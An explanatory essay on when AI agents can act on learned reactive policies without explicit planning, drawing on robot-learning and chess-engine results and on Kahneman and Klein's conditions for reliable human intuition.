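# When AI agents can be trusted to act on learned intuition without explicit planning

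## Learned policies, planning and what trusting them means

An AI agent is a system that observes its surroundings, acts on them, and observes the result. Robots, game-playing programs and language models that operate software are all agents. Many agents choose an action by running a trained neural network and taking the action it outputs, which is fast and resembles intuition. Others predict the results of several possible actions and pick one, which is slower and resembles deliberate planning. Anyone who deploys an agent needs to know when the fast method is good enough. Psychologists have a partial answer for human experts, whose intuition is reliable only where the environment is regular and they have had good feedback. How far this applies to machines is an open question.

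Suppose someone tells a robot arm to put a cup on a shelf. Its observations are camera images and readings from the sensors in its joints. Its actions are small movements of the hand and the opening or closing of the gripper. An agent's policy is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes this as a = π(z), where a is the action, π is the policy and z is whatever the agent has retained from its observations so far. After each action, the agent receives a new observation from the environment, updates z and chooses again. *RA-VLA* (2026) uses a definition typical of current robots, in which the policy takes a camera image, an instruction in words and the robot's own physical state, and outputs a short run of movements called an "action chunk".

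The loop matters because every action changes what the cameras show next. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example with a mug and notes that a closed gripper does not confirm a secure grasp. If the cup has slipped, the arm will carry nothing to the shelf unless a later observation leads to a correction.

A reactive policy outputs an action directly, without a separate procedure that generates and compares possible futures. Here, "learned intuition" means what such a policy has learned. The word "intuition" fits because the psychologist Herbert Simon, in *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?* (1992), defined it as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". In his account, a cue in the situation gives the expert access to something in memory, which supplies the answer.

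### Two ways to train a reactive policy

Imitation learning trains a policy on an expert's recorded actions, and behaviour cloning is its simplest form. A person steers the arm by remote control through many cup placements while a computer records each observation and the movement the person made. Training then adjusts the network to predict the movement from the observation. A common method is to minimise the penalty −log P(a*|s), where P(a*|s) is the probability the network assigns to the expert's action a* given the observation s. The penalty is about 0.1 when this probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. It measures only how well the network matches the demonstrator, not whether the cup reaches the shelf.

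Model-free reinforcement learning works from reward, by trial and error, without a separate model of how the environment responds. The arm tries movements, and a signal of, say, 1 when the cup stands on the shelf and 0 otherwise determines which movements become more likely. Because that signal arrives only at the end, many methods learn an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward that follows from taking action a in situation s. In Q-learning, a standard method, a step that brings reward r and leads to situation s′ changes the estimate like this:

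Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here the maximum is over the actions a′ available next, η sets how far the estimate moves, and γ, usually a little below 1, makes later reward count for less. The bracketed term is the difference between the old estimate and a better-informed one. Over many attempts, the value of success spreads backwards from the shelf to the lift and then to the grasp. Once the arm is in use, it can take the action with the highest estimate. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes model-free methods as relying on cached values and needing little computation at the moment of decision.

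*RL Token* (2026) notes that demonstrations limit what a cloned policy can do, whereas practice can uncover faster or more robust strategies that nobody demonstrated. Practice on a physical robot takes time and equipment, so roboticists often combine it with learning from demonstrations. In *EXPO-FT*, Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) judge pretrained robot policies to be consistently less reliable than real-world use requires, and improve them with reinforcement learning.

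### What a planner adds

Explicit planning means choosing an action by predicting and comparing the consequences of several options. It requires a set of candidate action sequences, a world model that predicts what will happen if the agent takes them, and a way to score the predicted results. *Agentic Robotics* (2026) describes the usual arrangement for robots, called model-predictive control, in which the robot executes only the first part of the best sequence and then plans again from new observations.

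V-JEPA 2-AC, a planning system from *V-JEPA 2* (2025), does this with real arms and real cups. Its world model learned from under 62 hours of video of a robot arm, with a record of the hand's position but no labels for the task or for success. An operator supplies an image of the goal, such as the cup in its final place. A network turns the current camera image and the goal image into arrays of numbers, z and z_g. The planner draws 800 candidates at random, runs each through the world model P, and measures how far the predicted array lies from the goal:

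E(a₁ … a_T) = ‖ P(a₁ … a_T; s, z) − z_g ‖₁

The double bars stand for a sum of absolute differences, s is the hand's current position, and T is the number of movements the planner looks ahead. In each of ten rounds, the planner keeps the candidates with the smallest distances and draws a new batch clustered around them. The arm then makes the first movement of the best sequence, which is at most about 13 cm. The camera takes a new picture, and the computation starts over. Each action takes 16 seconds to compute.

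This planning is modest, since T was 1 in the tests with those settings and the planner looked only one movement ahead. For picking up and placing an object, the researchers did the long-range planning by also supplying images of two intermediate stages, one with the object in the gripper and one with it near its destination.

Most of the planner is learned, too. Its world model is a trained network that, like a policy, can be wrong in unfamiliar situations. The planner's score, the distance to the goal, can also mislead. *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (2026) tested V-JEPA 2-AC on opening a drawer blocked by a cup. The arm had to move the cup aside first, a detour that the score misjudges, and the system succeeded in 3 of 20 trials.

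Even a perfect world model does not guarantee a good choice. *Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with two moves. Going down first always earns 20. Going up leads to one of two places with equal probability. In each place, one second move earns 30 and the other earns nothing, but the right move differs between them. A planner that fixes both moves in advance values going up at 15, so it goes down. A planner that accounts for seeing where it lands before choosing the second move goes up and earns 30 every time. Replanning at every step does not help the first planner, because it has already given up the better branch by the time it replans.

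### Where actual systems fall

Robot policies of the kind *RA-VLA* defines, which map images to motions, are at the reactive end of the spectrum. Even when the network outputs a chunk of several movements, which may look like a plan, it has not compared that chunk with any alternative.

Chess programs occupy several points further along. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes three designs. With behaviour cloning, a network takes in the board and assigns a probability to every move, and the program plays the most likely one. With action values, the network estimates the chance of winning after each legal move, of which there are about 30 in a typical position, and the program plays the best. With state values, the program uses the rules of chess to produce the position after each legal move, the network rates these positions, and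 the program plays the move that leads to the worst one for the opponent. This last design has a world model, the rules, and compares consequences, but it looks only one move ahead.

Full engines such as AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself, look deeper. AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many promising continuations while a network judges the positions along the way. In a tournament run by Ruoss and colleagues, AlphaZero reached an Elo rating of 1777 with its policy network alone, 1992 with its value network alone, and 2470 with 400 search simulations per move. A 400-point Elo lead means that the stronger side scores about ten points for every one its opponent scores. Search made AlphaZero much stronger, but networks trained differently play very strong chess without it.

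Roboticists also build systems that fall between purely learned policies and full planning. *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026) examines models that produce an action and a visual prediction of its consequences, so that a robot can sample several actions, compare the predicted outcomes and choose one. Choosing well was the hard part, and the scores the researchers tested recovered little of the improvement available from picking the best candidate. In *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026), a network trained on images and text writes a short program or a set of spatial constraints, which a separate planner or controller converts into motion.

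A language model that answers immediately belongs near the reactive end, since it uses no procedure for comparing outcomes. Many current models write out reasoning first, and that text may contain a plan. For example, a model asked to tidy a folder of files might list two ways to do it, predict what each would break, and choose one. But the text may instead contain a calculation, a restatement of the request, or a single course of action. Written reasoning moves a model towards the planning end only if the model uses it to predict and compare outcomes, and only if the model's action depends on that reasoning.

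The scale covers how an agent chooses an action, which can be quite different from how it was trained. *Reinforcement Learning* describes methods that use a world model during training to generate artificial experience and then train a policy on it. The planning happens during training, and the policy only reacts when it is used.

An agent without a separate planner may still plan inside its network. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that had learned Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one bad push can make the level unsolvable. They counted the agent as planning if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted under their influence. They could read intended box movements from the network's internal activity, found cases where it dropped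 an attractive route that would not work, and could steer the agent by altering its plans. The agent was built as a reactive policy, but it learned to do something very like a search.

### New cups, new rules and new goals

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent was trained on and those it meets in use. Some shift is nearly always present, because no two kitchens match. The kind of shift often matters more than its size. A blue cup in place of a white one, or a shelf ten centimetres further left, is a new instance of a familiar kind. A change of rules alters what actions do. If the cup is now full, for example, a tilt that used to be harmless spills the tea. A change of goal alters what counts as success, as when the person wants the arm to hold the cup up to the light instead of putting it on the shelf.

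In reinforcement learning, an environment has transition probabilities p(s′|s, a), which give the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward R(s, a). A new instance changes s but leaves p and R the same. A change of rules alters p, and a change of goal alters R. *Reinforcement Learning* likewise distinguishes generalising across states within one environment from generalising across environments.

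When only s is new, the rule for choosing actions that the policy has been approximating still gives the best action, and a good enough approximation will still work. When p or R has changed, the best rule is different. A policy that learned the old rule perfectly will now go wrong, unless its observations or instructions reveal the change and its training covered changes of that sort. Designers can therefore widen the range of changes a policy can handle by including them in training, for example by training an agent on thousands of randomly generated game levels whose rules vary.

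Two papers compare planners with learned policies on real robot arms. *V-JEPA 2* mostly tests new instances, using two laboratories that do not appear in the training data and ten trials per task in each. Its planner picked up a cup and placed it in 80 percent of trials, compared with 15 percent for Octo, a behaviour-cloned policy. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing a change of goal. The robot policy π0.5 succeeded in 53 percent of pick-and-place trials but in none when the task was only to lift an object, while the paper's largest planner succeeded in 27 percent of pick-and-place trials and 50 percent of lifting trials. Zholus and colleagues suspect that verbs such as "lift" were rare in the policy's training data. They also caution that the figures are not a direct comparison, because the policy received its goal in words and the planner received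 a picture of the finished result.

Outside the laboratory, different kinds of change occur together. Gao and colleagues observe that recognising a new cup is not enough to determine how to grip it, and that when the task, surroundings and robot body all change at once, it is hard to tell what needs adapting.

### Trust as a claim about a task

Trusting an agent with a task means claiming that its failure rate is acceptable given how much harm a failure would do, and that someone or something is likely to notice failures before the damage happens or becomes permanent. The claim applies to a particular task under particular conditions. Someone might trust a robot arm to handle plastic cups in an empty kitchen but not hot tea beside a child, even though its policy is the same in both cases.

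Suppose that the arm drops one cup in fifty. This is a nuisance with plastic cups, but with crystal at £100 apiece the breakages average £2 for every cup the arm tries to shelve, and a person may be cheaper. The harm also depends on whether the arm detects its failures. An arm that detects a missed grasp and tries again loses a few seconds, while one that carries on through the remaining motions may signal success with the cup lying on its side at the edge of the table. Gao and colleagues make the related point that a failure can leave a robot in a state from which its original plan cannot continue.

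The failure rate has to be estimated from trials, and robot trials are few. V-JEPA 2-AC's 80 percent success rate with the cup amounts to 16 successes in 20 attempts, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 56 and 94 percent. Showing with 95 percent confidence that failures are rarer than one in a thousand takes about 3,000 independent attempts with no failures. Even then, the result applies only to conditions like those in the trials, and if the rules or goal change, the earlier trials are evidence about a different task.

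None of this requires the agent to plan, and planning can be a disadvantage. A robot arm that computes for 16 seconds before each movement will not catch a cup that has begun to slide off the shelf, but one running a reactive policy might.

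## When human experts' intuition is reliable

Two schools of psychology gave seemingly incompatible answers to whether people's fast, unplanned judgements deserve trust. Researchers in Gary Klein's school, naturalistic decision making, watch professionals at work and are mostly impressed. Researchers in Daniel Kahneman's school, heuristics and biases, compare professionals with formulas and the rules of statistics, and mostly find errors. Kahneman and Klein set out to map their disagreement, and reported in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that they found surprisingly little of it.

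In "Conditions for Intuitive Expertise" (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed that people develop reliable intuition only when the environment is regular and they have had a good opportunity to learn its regularities. They also agreed that a person's confidence is a poor sign that either condition holds. The paper is a review by two people, not an experiment, but their agreement carries some weight because each had reasons to resist the half of the conclusion that the other favored, and their evidence came from very different sources.

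### Fire commanders, nurses and clinicians

Klein's evidence began with a 1986 study, conducted with two colleagues, of how commanders of firefighting crews decide when they have no time to list their options. Commanders usually thought of one option and needed no other, although the researchers had expected them to narrow the choice to two and compare those. More than ten years of real and imagined fires had given the commanders a stock of patterns, and recognising one brought a plausible action to mind. They then imagined carrying it out in the building at hand and ordered it if they saw no flaw. Otherwise they adjusted it, and turned to another idea only when no easy adjustment would do. Klein called this the recognition-primed decision model, and researchers have since found the same process in military command, system design and the management of offshore oil installations.

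Stuart_Armstrong, in a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a fire in a laundry chute. The commander recognises it as a vertical shaft fire that has only just started, and immediately thinks of sending crews with hoses to the first and second floors. Smoke under the eaves would mean that the fire had already reached the fourth floor, which would call for a different response.

Commanders who imagine carrying out an action are doing part of explicit planning. They predict what the action will lead to, but they look for one that will do rather than comparing many candidates to find the best, as a planner such as V-JEPA 2-AC does. Klein therefore observed recognition followed by a short check, and both contributed to the commanders' good decisions.

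Crandall and Getchell-Reiter (1993) studied nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not say how they knew. The researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified a set of cues they were using. Some of these cues were new to the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses from another hospital confirmed the findings, which then became the basis of a training programme.

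Field studies like these mostly identify experts by their reputation among colleagues and compare good practitioners with ordinary ones. This is a weakness because a formula might have outperformed both groups.

In 1954, Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with simple statistical models at predicting outcomes such as academic success and violence. The models were more accurate in almost every case, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had. Grove and colleagues (2000) later reviewed 136 such comparisons, most of them from clinical psychology and medicine. The algorithms did better in 63 studies, the clinicians in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference.

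In an experiment in Meehl's tradition, Goldberg (1970) asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, then fitted a simple formula to each clinician's judgements. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it copied. Kahneman and Klein think the only plausible explanation is that human judgements are noisy. The formula kept the clinician's way of weighing the evidence but removed the inconsistency. Behaviour cloning with a large network is the same procedure on a larger scale, so the network can be more accurate than the expert it imitates, at least on cases like those it learned from.

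### A regular environment and a chance to learn it

Kahneman and Klein reconcile the two bodies of evidence by looking at the task. An environment has high validity if identifiable cues have stable relationships with later events or with the results of possible actions. There are very likely early signs that a burning building is about to collapse or that a baby's infection will soon become obvious. But public information is unlikely to predict the price of a particular share, because if it could, the price would already reflect it.

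An environment can be highly valid even when its outcomes are uncertain. Kahneman and Klein count poker as highly valid because skill improves a player's bets, even though good players lose many hands.

People can use regularities only once they have learned them, which takes prolonged practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. The amount of practice needed varies widely. A child can learn to tell dogs from cats without thousands of examples, whereas the usual estimate for a chess master is 10,000 hours. Larrick and Feiler (2015) note in *Expertise in Decision Making* that some players became grandmasters in only 3,000 hours, and that the 10,000-hour estimate comes from people talented enough to keep going. Even long practice can leave gaps. If a skyscraper's heat shielding is unexpectedly damaged, a fire there follows the same physics as any other, but firefighters' experience hasn't taught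 them how it will behave.

Meehl's clinicians mostly worked with weak cues and noisy outcomes. Formulas predicted better than they did because the formulas detected faint regularities and applied them consistently, though they were still often wrong. According to Kahneman and Klein, studies in this tradition have not found clinicians missing a highly valid cue that the algorithm used. Algorithms also outperform people in extremely predictable environments, because human attention lapses.

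James Shanteau (1992) sorted professions by whether experience brought real skill. Those that did well included livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and grain inspectors. Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts did poorly. The features that distinguished the first group included predictable outcomes, ample experience and good feedback. Shanteau also thought it helps if the thing being judged is static, like soil or grain. The success of fire commanders suggests that this is helpful but not required, which matters for robots because their surroundings are rarely static.

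Judging an environment's validity by how well experts perform in it risks circularity. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that highly educated experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts, and Kahneman and Klein infer from this that the environment is unpredictable. If experts' failure were the only sign of low validity, the validity condition would fit any result and so could not predict where intuition will work. The argument about share prices avoids this problem because it does not depend on how traders perform. A more general solution is to give the best available statistical model the same cues and see how well it predicts new cases. Success would prove that the cues carry information, but failure would not prove that they carry none, because a better model might find some.

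### Kind and wicked environments

Feedback can be fast, frequent and clear and still teach the wrong lesson. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells the story of an early twentieth-century New York physician known for spotting typhoid before anyone else could. He believed that the tongue's appearance revealed the disease, so he felt each patient's tongue before making his prediction. He was always right, but only because his unwashed hands were spreading typhoid from patient to patient, so more practice would have made him more confident without correcting his mistake.

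Robin Hogarth calls such an environment wicked. In a kind environment, by contrast, feedback is accurate and plentiful and links outcomes to the right actions. The 2015 paper defines the two terms more precisely by separating the setting in which someone learns from the setting in which they use what they learned. The environment is kind if the two settings match or differ only by random noise, and wicked if they differ systematically.

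The paper's running example is a manager who picks job candidates by a test score. The manager never sees how the rejected candidates would have performed, so part of the evidence about the test is missing. If the people hired also get excellent mentors, they do well partly because of the mentoring, which makes the test look better than it is. The strongest candidates may later stop applying, so that a rule that fitted the old pool no longer fits the new one. A larger sample reduces random noise but may not fix any of these problems.

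This mismatch is very close to what machine-learning researchers call distribution shift. Hogarth and colleagues also show that a learner's own actions can create it. A manager who abandons a new process after a bad start never finds out whether it would have worked, so any mistaken belief about it persists. An agent that learns by trial and error can make the same mistake if it stops trying an action too soon.

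### Partial skill and misplaced confidence

Shanteau listed nurses, physicians and auditors both among the professions whose experts perform well and among those whose experts perform poorly. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for professionals being skilled at some of their tasks but not others, and think it is the rule. An auditor may be expert at checking accounts receivable but much weaker at noticing signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. Financial analysts may be good at judging whether a company will sell its products, but that skill does not enable them to judge whether its shares are underpriced.

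Klein was thinking of people who do their usual task in an unfamiliar situation, like a robot arm that encounters a strange cup. Kahneman was thinking of people who apply their knowledge to a new purpose, like an arm that has learned to shelve cups and now has to hold one up to the light. In Kahneman's cases, success at the familiar task makes people confident about the unfamiliar one, and feedback on the unfamiliar one is often too late or too ambiguous to correct that confidence.

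Knowing one's limits is separate from skill, and Kahneman and Klein do not list it among the conditions. People have no inner signal that distinguishes a skilled intuition from a bad guess. Their confidence often depends on how consistent the information is, so weak, repetitive evidence can make them very sure. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt certain that he could tell how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no value, yet he still felt certain. Larrick and Feiler write that, across many kinds of judgement, people who are 90 percent confident of a prediction are typically right about 70 percent of the time.

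In Klein's experience, weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists tend to refuse questions outside their competence. Kahneman and Klein link this to standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes. They base this on observation and offer no measurements comparable to those on overconfidence.

They also distinguish noticing that a case is unusual from judging whether one's own hunch is sound. Some physicians are good at noticing when a case fits no familiar category and needs a deliberate search for the diagnosis. Judging one's own hunches is much harder, and even experts seem to have little skill at it. An expert may therefore recognize an unfamiliar case more reliably than a mistaken hunch.

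### How much deliberation adds

Chess is a demanding test of whether experts need to deliberate at all, because it meets both conditions about as well as any human activity. The rules never change, and every game ends in a clear result. If masters relied only on recognition, taking away their thinking time should do little harm to their play.

In *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, Vidulich and Tsang (2026) compared how 20 grandmasters played in tournaments that allowed about three minutes per move and in tournaments that allowed 7.5 seconds. They kept 104 pairs of games, so that each player faced the same opponents at both speeds, and used a chess engine to measure how far each move fell short of the best one. The average loss nearly doubled at the faster speed, from 0.20 to 0.38 of a pawn per move, and 18 of the 20 players did worse. Quick play was still very good, since the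 engine could not improve on about 73 percent of the moves it scored in the faster games.

In an experiment by Moxley and colleagues (2012), summarised by Vidulich and Tsang, chess players thought aloud while they spent up to five minutes finding the best move in each position. Software then rated the first move they mentioned and the one they finally chose. Both the stronger group (mean Elo rating 2194) and the weaker group (1836) improved on their first move, especially in difficult positions. The stronger players kept their first move 73 percent of the time in easy positions but only 22 percent of the time in difficult ones.

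In *Intuition in chess*, Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023) object that players in such experiments typically spend a couple of minutes familiarizing themselves with the position before they name a move, so the first move is not purely intuitive. If so, the gap between an immediate choice and a considered one may be even wider than Moxley and colleagues measured. Chassy and colleagues showed positions for five seconds each to 63 players, from candidate masters to some of the best in the world, and asked which side stood better and by how much. Playing strength accounted for 44 percent of the variation in error, so strong players evidently see a great deal at a glance, though they still benefit from thinking longer.

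In 2026 Neuroscience News reported an analysis of professional chess games which found that, in positions an engine rated equally difficult, faster moves were better. The explanation given is that players take longer when they find a position hard. This is compatible with the tournament results, which compare the same players under different time limits. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 12 million online games and used an engine to estimate how much a deeper search would improve the choice of move in each position. Players thought longer where it would help more, and stronger players did so to a greater degree. Part of their expertise seems to be knowing when their first idea needs more thought.

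Outside chess, analysis can make experts less accurate. Larrick and Feiler describe a study in which doctors diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. Reading a list of the visible signs before looking at the photograph made trainees more accurate but dermatologists and family doctors less accurate. *When should I trust my gut?* (2012) reports two laboratory studies, one on basketball and one on authenticating designer handbags, in which intuition did better relative to analysis among people who knew the subject well than among people who did not.

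### When a familiar answer hides a better one

More time does not help much if the expert spends it looking in the wrong place. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, gave chess players unlimited time to find the shortest win in a position that had two. One was a five-move "smothered mate", in which White gives up the queen and then checkmates a king hemmed in by its own pieces. Young players learn this pattern early. The other was a less familiar three-move checkmate. They then showed the players who missed the shorter win nearly the same position, with one bishop moved so that only the three-move win remained. Weaker players saw only this second version.

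| Skill level | Found the three-move win with the smothered mate available | Found it with the smothered mate removed | Other experts' prediction for the version with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster | 100% | not shown | not reported |
| International master | 50% | 100% | 86% |
| Master | 18% | 100% | 74% |
| Candidate master | 0% | 100% | 59% |
| Class A | not shown | 63% | not reported |
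| Class B | not shown | 13% | not reported |
| Class C (average) | not shown | 0% | not reported |

The familiar pattern made strong players perform like players rated about 600 Elo points lower, who would normally have almost no chance against them. The groups were small, with 6 to 11 players at each of the top four levels, but the results are consistent. The last column shows the guesses of 12 other experts, who saw both solutions and badly overestimated how many players would find the shorter one.

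*The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (2010) explains what went wrong. Bilalić and colleagues tracked the eye movements of new groups of candidate masters. Those with both solutions on the board said they were looking for a shorter win, but none found one, and their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the smothered mate.

Experts reject a first idea more easily when it is bad than when it works but isn't the best option. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, found that every expert in their experiment avoided the familiar move when it was a blunder. The recognition-primed decision model suggests that experts avoid a blunder because they imagine playing it and see it fail, whereas the smothered mate passes this test since it does win. A quick mental check is better at rejecting an action that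 fails than at finding one that would work better.

### From experts to trained policies

These findings extend to trained policies only by analogy. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, uses Klein's research to argue that AI tools should help people weigh the evidence for and against their own hypotheses. That argument concerns the user's judgement. Neither Miller nor the studies of firefighters, nurses, clinicians and chess players tested the conditions together on an AI agent. A direct test would train the same kind of policy many times while varying the regularity of the environment, the range of situations in training and the quality of the feedback, and measure how often each version fails.

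Kahneman and Klein list conditions that should be met before an algorithm replaces a professional, and these apply directly to AI agents because a trained policy is an algorithm. The conditions are confidence that the algorithm uses the right variables, a reliable measure of success, a body of similar cases, enough benefit to justify the cost, and little risk that changing conditions will make the algorithm obsolete. For a trained policy, that last risk is distribution shift. Kahneman and Klein also want people to keep supervising the algorithm, though they note that operators become less vigilant once it is in charge.

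The analogy with human experts may be too pessimistic about AI agents in environments where cues predict outcomes only weakly. A network can learn from more chess games than a person could play in many lifetimes, and it does not get tired. The same strengths let Meehl's formulas beat clinicians. In these environments, a learned policy may often be wrong and still do better than the available human.

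Human experts' record may be too optimistic a guide to how agents will handle unfamiliar situations. A fire commander in a strange building knows about stairs, gravity and frightened people, and can stop to think. A policy trained only on demonstrations can draw only on what they contained, although one built on a network trained on large collections of text and images has more to draw on. The commander also imagines how an action would play out before taking it. Human experts' record partly reflects this safeguard, which a reactive policy lacks. Meehl's clinicians made separate predictions about separate patients, but an agent acts repeatedly, so its errors can compound as one small mistake leads to unfamiliar states and further mistakes.

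With those reservations, each finding about people corresponds to something that an engineer can measure in a policy.

| Finding about human experts | Property of a trained policy | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Intuition needs stable links between cues and outcomes | Predictability of outcomes | How accurately the best available model, given the policy's observations, predicts the results of actions in new trials |
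| Experts need long practice in the situations they will face | Coverage | The share of situations in use that resemble the training data, and separate success rates for new instances, rules and goals |
| Feedback must be rapid and unequivocal, and must not mislead | Quality of feedback | The delay between an action and its training signal, and how often that signal agrees with a careful check of the result |
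| Confidence is a poor sign of accuracy | Calibration | How often the policy succeeds when its stated confidence is 90 percent, and the same for other levels |
| Some experts notice when a case fits no familiar pattern | Detection of the unfamiliar | The share of deliberately strange situations that trigger a warning, and the share of ordinary ones that do so by mistake |

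## The case that a well-trained policy is enough

A fire commander imagines an action before ordering it, but a reactive policy has no separate procedure for doing this. That may matter less than it seems, because training can do in advance much of the work that a planner does when deciding. A network can learn to reproduce a slow planner's answers, and a network trained only to act well may learn to plan internally without being designed to.

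### Doing the planning in advance

Amortised planning means doing the slow computation once, during training, and reusing the results in every later decision. Developers run a slow planner on a huge number of situations, record its outputs and train a network to predict them. The network can then approximate the planner's output almost instantly. This is only worthwhile if the network also works well in situations the planner never labelled, since otherwise a lookup table would do.

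Chess is a good test because it can't be memorised. Almost every new game contains many positions that are missing from even the largest collection of old games. To build the ChessBench dataset, Ruoss and colleagues took 10 million games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16, a top engine that searches through possible continuations, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in the positions in those games. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, called action values, which would have taken one copy of Stockfish about 24 years.

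The researchers then trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict these estimates. The largest had 270 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Given a position s and a move a, it outputs a probability for each of 128 equal bands covering win chances from 0 to 100 percent. Averaging over the bands gives a single estimate, Q(s, a), and the program plays the legal move with the highest Q(s, a).

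The program never generates the position that a move leads to or the opponent's replies. It still reached a rating of 2895 in blitz (fast) games against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level on that site. It also solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 chess puzzles, each of which required getting every move in the sequence right. Only 1.33 percent of the puzzles' starting positions appeared in the training data, so memory cannot explain the result.

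This program compares a score for every move, so it is a little less purely reactive than a behaviour-cloned policy. The researchers also trained a cloned version to predict Stockfish's best move. Among small networks with 9 million parameters, the cloned version solved 65.7 percent of puzzles, while the version trained on action values solved 83.3 percent. Most of the gap seems to come from the amount of data, because each position supplies one best move but about 30 action values. A further experiment with equal amounts of data largely confirmed this. Cloning also discards information about how good the other moves were. Robot demonstrations lack the same kind of information, because they record only what the person did.

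### How much search still adds

Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament between programs with and without search. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, is the most informative entrant because it played in three versions: policy network alone, value network alone, and 400 simulations of Monte Carlo tree search per move.

Elo ratings convert into expected scores, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. If one side's rating is higher by d, its expected score per game is

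E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Leela with search is rated 566 Elo points above its own policy network, so its expected score against that network is about 0.96. It is rated 440 points above the value network, which gives an expected score of about 0.93.

| Program | Search | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved | Expected score of Leela with search against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela, policy network only | None | 2292 | 88.6% | 0.96 |
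| ChessBench transformer, 270 million parameters | None | 2299 | 95.4% | 0.96 |
| Leela, value network only | One move ahead | 2418 | 95.9% | 0.93 |
| AlphaZero with search | 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% | 0.90 |
| Stockfish, as used for the labels | 50 ms per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% | 0.70 |
| Leela with search | 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% | – |

The policy network that plays at 2292 Elo wins almost no games against the same engine with search switched on. The Elo gap exaggerates the practical difference in one respect, because a chess opponent tries to exploit every mistake and most tasks have no such opponent. The puzzles come closer to measuring a plain failure rate. The transformer fails about one puzzle in 22 and Leela with search about one in 250, and whether the transformer's rate is good enough depends on how much harm a failure would do.

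The 2895 rating also needs some care, because the same transformer rated only 2299 against other programs on Lichess. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid calling such networks "grandmaster" because nearly all the evidence from games against humans comes from online blitz, where ratings run well above over-the-board ratings. Nobody has tested these networks in slow games, which give a human opponent time to deliberate.

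The program also used a planner, Stockfish, to finish some games that the network was already winning. Its training data labeled every forced checkmate as a 100 percent chance of winning, so the network could not distinguish a checkmate in three moves from one in five. With several winning plans available, it might switch between them and never finish any. The researchers therefore added a rule that if the top five moves all scored above 99 percent and Stockfish confirmed this, the program played whichever of the five Stockfish ranked highest.

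More importantly, search produced the training labels. The same is true of Leela, whose policy network learns to match how often the tree search visited each move. These results therefore show that planning can happen before the agent acts, which is enough to support the argument from amortised planning. But this requires a planner that already works, an accurate simulator for it to run on, and enough computing time to label an enormous number of situations. Chess meets all these requirements, but a kitchen does not, and robot policies mostly learn from far smaller collections of human demonstrations.

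### Learning without a planner's answers

A policy can sometimes learn to solve planning problems without labels from a planner. In *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods*, Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2023) trained networks by reinforcement learning on small instances of classic planning puzzles and tested them on larger ones. In Blocks, the task is to rearrange blocks into a given tower. Networks trained on problems with four to seven blocks solved all 23 test problems, which had 8 to 17 blocks. A conventional planner found the shortest solutions to 16 of these problems within ten minutes. Those solutions took 476 moves in total, and the policy's took 478. This is an impressive result for a policy that does no search, because finding the shortest solution is computationally intractable in general.

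The policy did worse on Logistics, in which trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages between cities. It solved 17 of 22 problems when the researchers stopped it from revisiting old states. On the 15 of these where they knew the shortest solution, it took 23,839 steps in total instead of 308. Ståhlberg and colleagues trace the failures to known limits on what this type of network can express and to a conflict between solving every instance and solving each one in the fewest steps. They consider the learning method itself sound. Their policy needs the set of states it can reach in one step, so it relies on the rules of the puzzle even though it looks no further ahead.

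### Searchless chess since ChessBench

Later chess networks are stronger and need much less computation. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) changed how the network represents the geometry of the board. Its policy network, which picks a move in a single pass, reached 2347 on a scale that fixes the ChessBench transformer at 2299. It used about a thirtieth of the computation per move, while the ChessBench program needs a pass for every legal move. A newer version, described in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), reaches 2374 when it plays its policy network's first choice and 2466 when it rates the position after each legal move.

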